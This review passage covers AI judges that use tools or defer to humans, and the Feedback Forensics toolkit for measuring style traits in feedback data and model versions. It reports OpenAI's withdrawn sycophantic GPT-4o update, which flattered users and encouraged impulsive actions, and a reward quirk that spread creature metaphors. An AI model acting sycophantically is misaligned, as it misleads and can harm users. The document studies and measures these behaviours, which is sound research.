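The results support the earlier finding that access to tools isn't enough. On pairs with checkable answers, the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 65.5% without code execution and 65.7% with it. After training, it scored 75.7%. Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 74.8% to 78.0% without this training.

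In one example, a user asks for a letter written entirely in capitals, with at least 40 Os. The untrained Qwen3-8B counted without running code, found 23 in one response and 20 in the other, and picked the wrong one. TIR-Judge's code counted 58 and 60, and found that the second response wasn't all in capitals. Xu and colleagues also trained a version without code execution on the same data. It did worse than TIR-Judge on reasoning and following instructions, but slightly better on chat and safety.

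Other tool-using judges have been less successful. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges that use tools or several checking steps with three that only reason in text. On the benchmark RM-Bench, the text-only judges scored between 70.4% and 73.9%. Of the other five, TIR-Judge scored 83.7% and the rest scored below 70.4%. One of these, Themis, scored 50.2%, close to chance. Findeis and colleagues had also failed to get Themis above chance, and wondered whether their own set-up was at fault.

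On another benchmark, JudgeBench, You and colleagues put TIR-Judge at 66.7%, just behind the best text-only judge at 67.7%. Xu and colleagues report 72.0% for the version of TIR-Judge whose scores the survey uses on the other two benchmarks, which would put it ahead. The other four score far lower in either case. The judges also differ in their underlying models and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools. You and colleagues note that such benchmarks only partly test the ability to look for evidence.

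Findeis and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on AI judges could overfit models to the judges' preferences, and argue that AI judges should complement human judgement rather than replace it. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) proposes one way to divide the work. An AI judge first grades a short factual answer without searching the web. If the judge is too uncertain, it searches and grades the answer again, and if it is still too uncertain, it leaves the answer for a person. The researchers set the two uncertainty cut-offs using examples with known answers, so that the error rate among the judge's own decisions should stay below a chosen limit.

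With a limit of 20%, one small open model settled about 45% of answers to trivia questions without searching. Badshah and colleagues did not include human reviewers, so they did not test how well people would handle the cases the judge leaves to them. Those cases may well be the hardest. On the long factual answers in the Apple study, human annotators were wrong on nearly a quarter of the pairs they didn't call a tie.

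## Measurements of personality in feedback data and released models

In *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, Findeis (2026) points out that users often care about style and tone as well as correctness, and that existing benchmarks don't test style and tone well. A web search can confirm a fact in an answer, but not whether the answer should be chatty or formal. Feedback Forensics, an open-source toolkit with a public web app, is an attempt to measure style and tone. Its developers revised their September 2025 paper about the toolkit in 2026.

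Findeis and colleagues use "personality trait" loosely to mean any feature of a model's responses that sets it apart from other models and that people don't usually consider a capability. This includes writing style but not coding skill. The term doesn't imply a human-like character, and it covers some traits that human personality tests don't, such as heavy formatting and refusing to answer.

### Two unplanned changes in ChatGPT

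In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update within days because it was sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The model did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

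The second case concerns OpenAI's models, which mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often from GPT-5.1 onwards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which OpenAI had unintentionally given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, the mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions, so a reward meant for one setting had changed the model's style in others.

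### How the toolkit measures a trait

Feedback Forensics reuses ICAI's testing step, with traits in place of principles. For each pair of responses, an AI judge marks which one shows more of each trait, or that the two don't differ on it. The toolkit then compares these marks either with people's choices, to show which traits people tend to favour, or with a record of which model wrote each response, to show which traits distinguish a model.

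The result is a number called strength:

kappa = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

strength = kappa × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one response as showing more of the trait. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. Suppose the judge finds one response more polite in 60% of pairs, and people chose the more polite response in 65% of those. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30, and strength is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. Strength runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means people tended to choose the response with less of the trait. The Feedback Forensics app gives the formula as 2 × (agreement − 0.5) × relevance, which is equivalent.

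Chance agreement is always 50% because the toolkit shuffles the responses before the judge sees them. The usual version of kappa instead estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator picks the first or second response. In the model comparisons, the model under test always has the same position in the stored data, so the usual kappa would be zero or undefined for every trait.

The standard list has 40 traits, covering format, tone, engagement and sycophancy, safety, and reasoning. Findeis and colleagues chose them from research papers, online discussions and automated searches of feedback data, and acknowledge that the list is incomplete. In a trial for the 2026 revision, ICAI and a similar tool called VibeCheck found possible gaps, including level of detail and technical complexity. The toolkit can also use the steps of ICAI to propose new traits, which is how it would find one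 that nobody would think to list, such as the goblins. Most of the published experiments use the preset traits, so they provide little evidence of how well this works.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge in the main experiments. To check it, two of the researchers labelled 101 Chatbot Arena pairs for ten traits without seeing its answers. The 2025 version had only one human labeller. When a trait was relevant according to both the judge and the combined human labels, the two matched on which response showed it 88% of the time on average. The two researchers agreed with each other equally often. The judge did very well on verbosity, at 95%, and poorly on factual correctness, at 64%.

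Deciding whether a trait applied at all was harder. For politeness, the two people agreed in 78% of pairs, barely more than expected by chance given how often each used the label. Relevance is half of the strength formula, so this uncertainty affects the results directly. The check also left out 30 of the 40 traits, including enthusiasm and compliments to the user.

### Traits that annotators favour

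Findeis and colleagues applied the toolkit to human choices from Chatbot Arena, PRISM and MultiPref. The Chatbot Arena data consisted of 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Two experts (people with a graduate degree in the relevant field) and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair. The 2025 paper already included these results, and the revision added confidence intervals and significance tests. The MultiPref column below combines all the human annotators.

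| Trait of the response | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| More concise | −0.09 | −0.29 | −0.23 |
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| More polite | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| More formal language | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| More ethical considerations | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The Chatbot Arena preferences are mild. One response had more structured formatting in 71% of pairs, and users chose it in about 62% of those. One response was wordier in 96% of pairs, and users chose it in about 58% of those, close to the figure from the ICAI bias experiment. Like ICAI's principles, these results are only correlations, which is all Findeis and colleagues mean when they call a trait "encouraged".

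The figure for factual correctness needs particular caution because the judge did not look anything up and often gave the same answer for correctness as for formatting, verbosity and confidence. Findeis and colleagues think these links are often real but may be exaggerated by the judge's own biases. Some of the apparent preference for correct answers could therefore be a preference for answers that look authoritative.

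Preferences also depend on the task. In the 2025 version, Findeis and colleagues split the Chatbot Arena data by topic and found that users favoured concise responses for professional emails (0.10) but not for song lyrics (−0.12). Averaging over all prompts hides these differences, and a model trained on the combined data might write emails that are too long.

A low strength score can also obscure a clear preference on a rare trait. Agreeing with a user who is factually wrong has a strength of only 0.02 in the Chatbot Arena data, but in the roughly 5% of pairs where the responses differed on this trait, users chose the one that went along with the error nearly two-thirds of the time. That preference could make a model sycophantic. Findeis and colleagues have good reason to weight strength by relevance. Without the weighting, offensiveness would be the most favoured trait in the dataset, based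 on 70 pairs out of 10,000. The toolkit also reports kappa, which is useful to check when looking for sycophancy.

MultiPref lets readers compare different annotators on the same pairs. The two sets of expert choices favoured verbosity with strengths of 0.30 and 0.32, compared with 0.37 for both non-expert sets and 0.38 for OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, used as an AI judge. The gap between GPT-4-Turbo and the non-experts is too small to mean much here, but it is clearer for structured formatting, where GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.29 and the non-experts 0.25 and 0.26.

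Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may follow simpler rules of thumb. That would be consistent with experts noticing errors that others miss, but experts would also produce weaker scores if they disagreed more among themselves. The 2026 revision repeated the comparison on 1,000 pairs, using GPT-4o-mini to mark the traits, and the experts again favoured verbosity less than the non-experts did. However, VibeCheck measured almost no length preference in the expert choices, although its results matched those of Feedback Forensics on the direction of the other eight traits tested. So the size of the experts' preference for length may depend on the tool.

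Preferences in PRISM resemble those in Chatbot Arena on verbosity, confidence and factual correctness, but PRISM's annotators preferred a more polite, more formal and less casual tone. This difference may be due to PRISM's controversial topics as well as to its annotators. The results also depend on the responses annotators had to choose from. For example, bold and italic text has a strength of only 0.01 in PRISM because the two responses differed in their use of it in just 2% of pairs. In those pairs, annotators usually chose the response with more of it.

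### Changes between model versions

The 2025 version compared six models from different developers. The comparison of successive Claude, GPT and Gemini models is new in the 2026 revision. For this comparison, Findeis and colleagues gave ten models 500 English prompts from Chatbot Arena and paired each response with one from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. A positive strength means the model showed more of the trait than GPT-4o did.

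| Model | Bold and italics | Verbosity | Compliments to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.42 | −0.26 | −0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.11 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.32 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.34 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.50 | −0.85 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.43 | −0.58 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
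| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.65 | 0.38 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.03 |

The largest change came between GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5.1-Chat. GPT-5-Chat formatted its responses heavily, while GPT-5.1-Chat used very little formatting and was the wordier of the two in at most about 8% of cases. Averaged over all 40 traits, the gap between the most different versions was 0.26 for the GPT models and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini. The newer models have converged on complimenting users about as much as GPT-4o did before the sycophantic update.

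Models with the same version number can differ considerably in personality. The standard GPT-5 scored −0.65 for bold and italics in the 2025 comparison, while GPT-5-Chat, the ChatGPT variant, scored 0.69 in 2026 against the same reference model.

Because a Gemini model had scored other Gemini models, the researchers repeated the scoring with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. One judge may give every model higher scores than another judge does, so they compared the changes in the Gemini and Claude models' scores with the change in the GPT models' scores. Relative to the GPT models, switching to the Claude judge lowered the Gemini models' strengths by 0.025 on average and raised the Claude models' by 0.016. Both changes are in the direction that favouritism would produce, but they are small.

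The judges disagreed more on individual traits than the averages show, because the differences partly cancel out. Changing the judge typically shifted the gap between two model families on a trait by around 0.1, and in one case by 0.54. The Gemini judge rated Gemini 2.5 Pro as more polite than GPT-4o (0.47), while the Claude judge rated it as less polite (−0.22). The judges also disagreed about GPT-5.1-Chat's use of casual language (0.03 and 0.63), though that model belongs to neither judge's family. Findeis and colleagues had included casual language in the paper's main chart of model changes but replaced it with a trait on which the judges agreed more, so the method looks more consistent in the chart than in the full results.

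Findeis and colleagues can't tell whether a judge is biased toward its own model family or just applies a different definition of a trait. They recommend confirming any difference on a single trait with a judge from another family. Judges from two families both found the large shifts in formatting and verbosity, giving GPT-5.1-Chat −0.85 for verbosity and all three Gemini models about 0.7 for bold and italics.

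### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the open-weights model Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Around the same time, Chatbot Arena was ranking a different, experimental version, and users noticed that the two behaved differently. The experimental model was no longer accessible, but the Chatbot Arena team had published many of its responses. Findeis and colleagues gave the public model the same prompts and compared its responses with the published ones.

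The Chatbot Arena version had a strength of 0.97 for verbosity, 0.96 for bold and italics, 0.95 for enthusiasm and 0.92 for compliments to the user. A strength of 0.95 means that the judge marked that version as more enthusiastic in at least about 95% of pairs. These gaps are far larger than the usual differences between judges, and favouritism is less of a concern because Meta made both models. The results were already in the 2025 paper.

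Anyone who used the leaderboard to choose the public model was therefore relying on votes for a model with a very different manner. It is less clear whether that manner helped it win votes. Chatbot Arena users in the 2024 data favoured longer and more formatted responses, but showed almost no preference for enthusiasm (0.03) or compliments (0.02). They also favoured responses that followed the requested format (0.07), which the experimental version did less well than the public one (−0.14).
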